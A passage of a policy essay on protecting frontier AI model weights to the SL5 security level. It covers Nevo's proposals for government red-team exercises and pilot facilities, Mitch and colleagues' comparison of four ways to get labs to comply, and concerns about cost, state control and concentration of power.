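The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already test defense contractors' security for free. Nevo wants much tougher quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems. The agencies would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' passwords. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

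These exercises would be the best available test of an SL5 site, but the lab might discover any secret flaw an agency used and report it to the manufacturer. An agency may therefore prefer to save its best ones for foreign targets. A lab that passed would then have withstood only the tools the agency was willing to risk.

**Accreditation.** Government inspectors could also approve private sites, which would address the SL5 draft's reliance on companies certifying themselves. The government would need enough inspectors who understand AI hardware, and Mitch and colleagues warn that it may lack the expertise to keep requirements up to date.

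### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes combining this help with research and construction in a two- to three-year program. The National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work across the Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments, intelligence agencies and research funders.

Some of the research would address problems that labs have trouble solving alone. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop tools that let ordinary engineers formally verify AI software. Other agencies would share tamper protection and emission control technologies, including some that the government has not shared before. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware and software through their supply chains, and the government might stockpile critical components, as it does with oil.

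The construction plan has three steps. Officials would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert an existing facility. The Defense or Energy Department would then build or fund small pilot sites that run models but don't pretrain them. The pilot sites could serve government customers and act as emergency shelters for models found after training to be critical to national security. Full-scale facilities would come last.

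Starting with small pilot sites makes sense because a failure there would cost much less than one in a full-scale building. Like RAND's inference facility, pilot sites would be fairly easy to isolate but couldn't protect a model that a spy had already copied during training.

The government would own the full-scale facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo says the government could require, reward or simply permit AI labs' use of SL5 tools, depending on how serious the need became.

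### Four ways to get labs to comply

Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts and studied seven security programs in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a regulator | High | High | High |
| Requirements for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
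| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgments about programs that don't exist yet. They are most useful for showing what a government would have to give up to get more security.

Mitch and colleagues sketch a law whose strictest rules would apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Inspectors would visit these developers, government teams would test their systems by attacking them, and the developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer might have 30 days to fix a critical security failure, but a thief could copy a 1-terabyte model in about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

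A fixed threshold would also weaken over time. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could take a tenth as many in about 27 months. It would then fall into a middle tier with yearly audits and only baseline rules. The regulator could lower the threshold, but would have to do so repeatedly.

Mitch and colleagues suggest capping fines at, for example, 2 percent of a company's annual revenue. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would then pay at most $1 billion, and might prefer that to slowing its research. It would find the regulator's power to halt training or deployment harder to disregard.

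Even this law, the strictest of the four approaches in the study, would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. None of the four, as described, would require SL5.

Purchasing rules would be easier to introduce because they wouldn't need a new law, but a lab that disliked them could decline government work. Mitch and colleagues also note that developers can already sell models to federal agencies through approved cloud services without applying all the same controls to the systems where they develop the models. To protect the weights, purchasing rules would have to cover the lab's own copies as well as the government's.

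An industry body would know the technology better and could update its rules faster, but its members would have to punish each other. Mitch and colleagues found that even industry-run programs in electricity and payment cards ultimately depended on powers that government had authorized, and the AI industry has no equivalent.

If policymakers accept that theft could cause catastrophic harm, a law covering all leading labs seems the best choice for SL3 and SL4, because it removes most of the advantage of skimping on security. SL5 is harder to justify as a legal requirement until someone has built and tested a site that meets it. Governments would do better to start by funding pilot sites and offering threat intelligence, personnel screening and teams that test defenses by attacking them.

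### Cost, state control and concentration of power

The most common objection to mandatory security is its cost. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation, shut out small companies and make US developers less competitive. They also worry that labs would do only enough to pass inspections. Tiered rules would spare most small developers, but a new company training frontier models would still face the full expense, which would favor the large companies already doing so.

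Government help could also become government control. A lab that depended on officials for clearances, intelligence and a place to run its models would find it hard to refuse their other requests. In a government-owned facility, officials could decide who entered and perhaps which models ran. An administration could use that power to favor friendly companies or to use a model in ways its developer opposed.

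A secure building keeps outsiders away from a powerful model but doesn't restrain the people in charge of it, and strict secrecy leaves fewer witnesses if they misuse it. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, labs should have controls that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers can't get around. The two-person rule would help only if the second person were willing to refuse the chief executive.

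Mitch and colleagues' proposed law would let employees report violations confidentially to the regulator and would ban retaliation. These protections are a useful check on a private lab, but they are much less useful at a government-owned site, where the operator and the regulator could both answer to the same president. A government-owned site would need overseers outside the executive branch, such as cleared members of Congress and their staff, and they would need the right to see what the models were doing.
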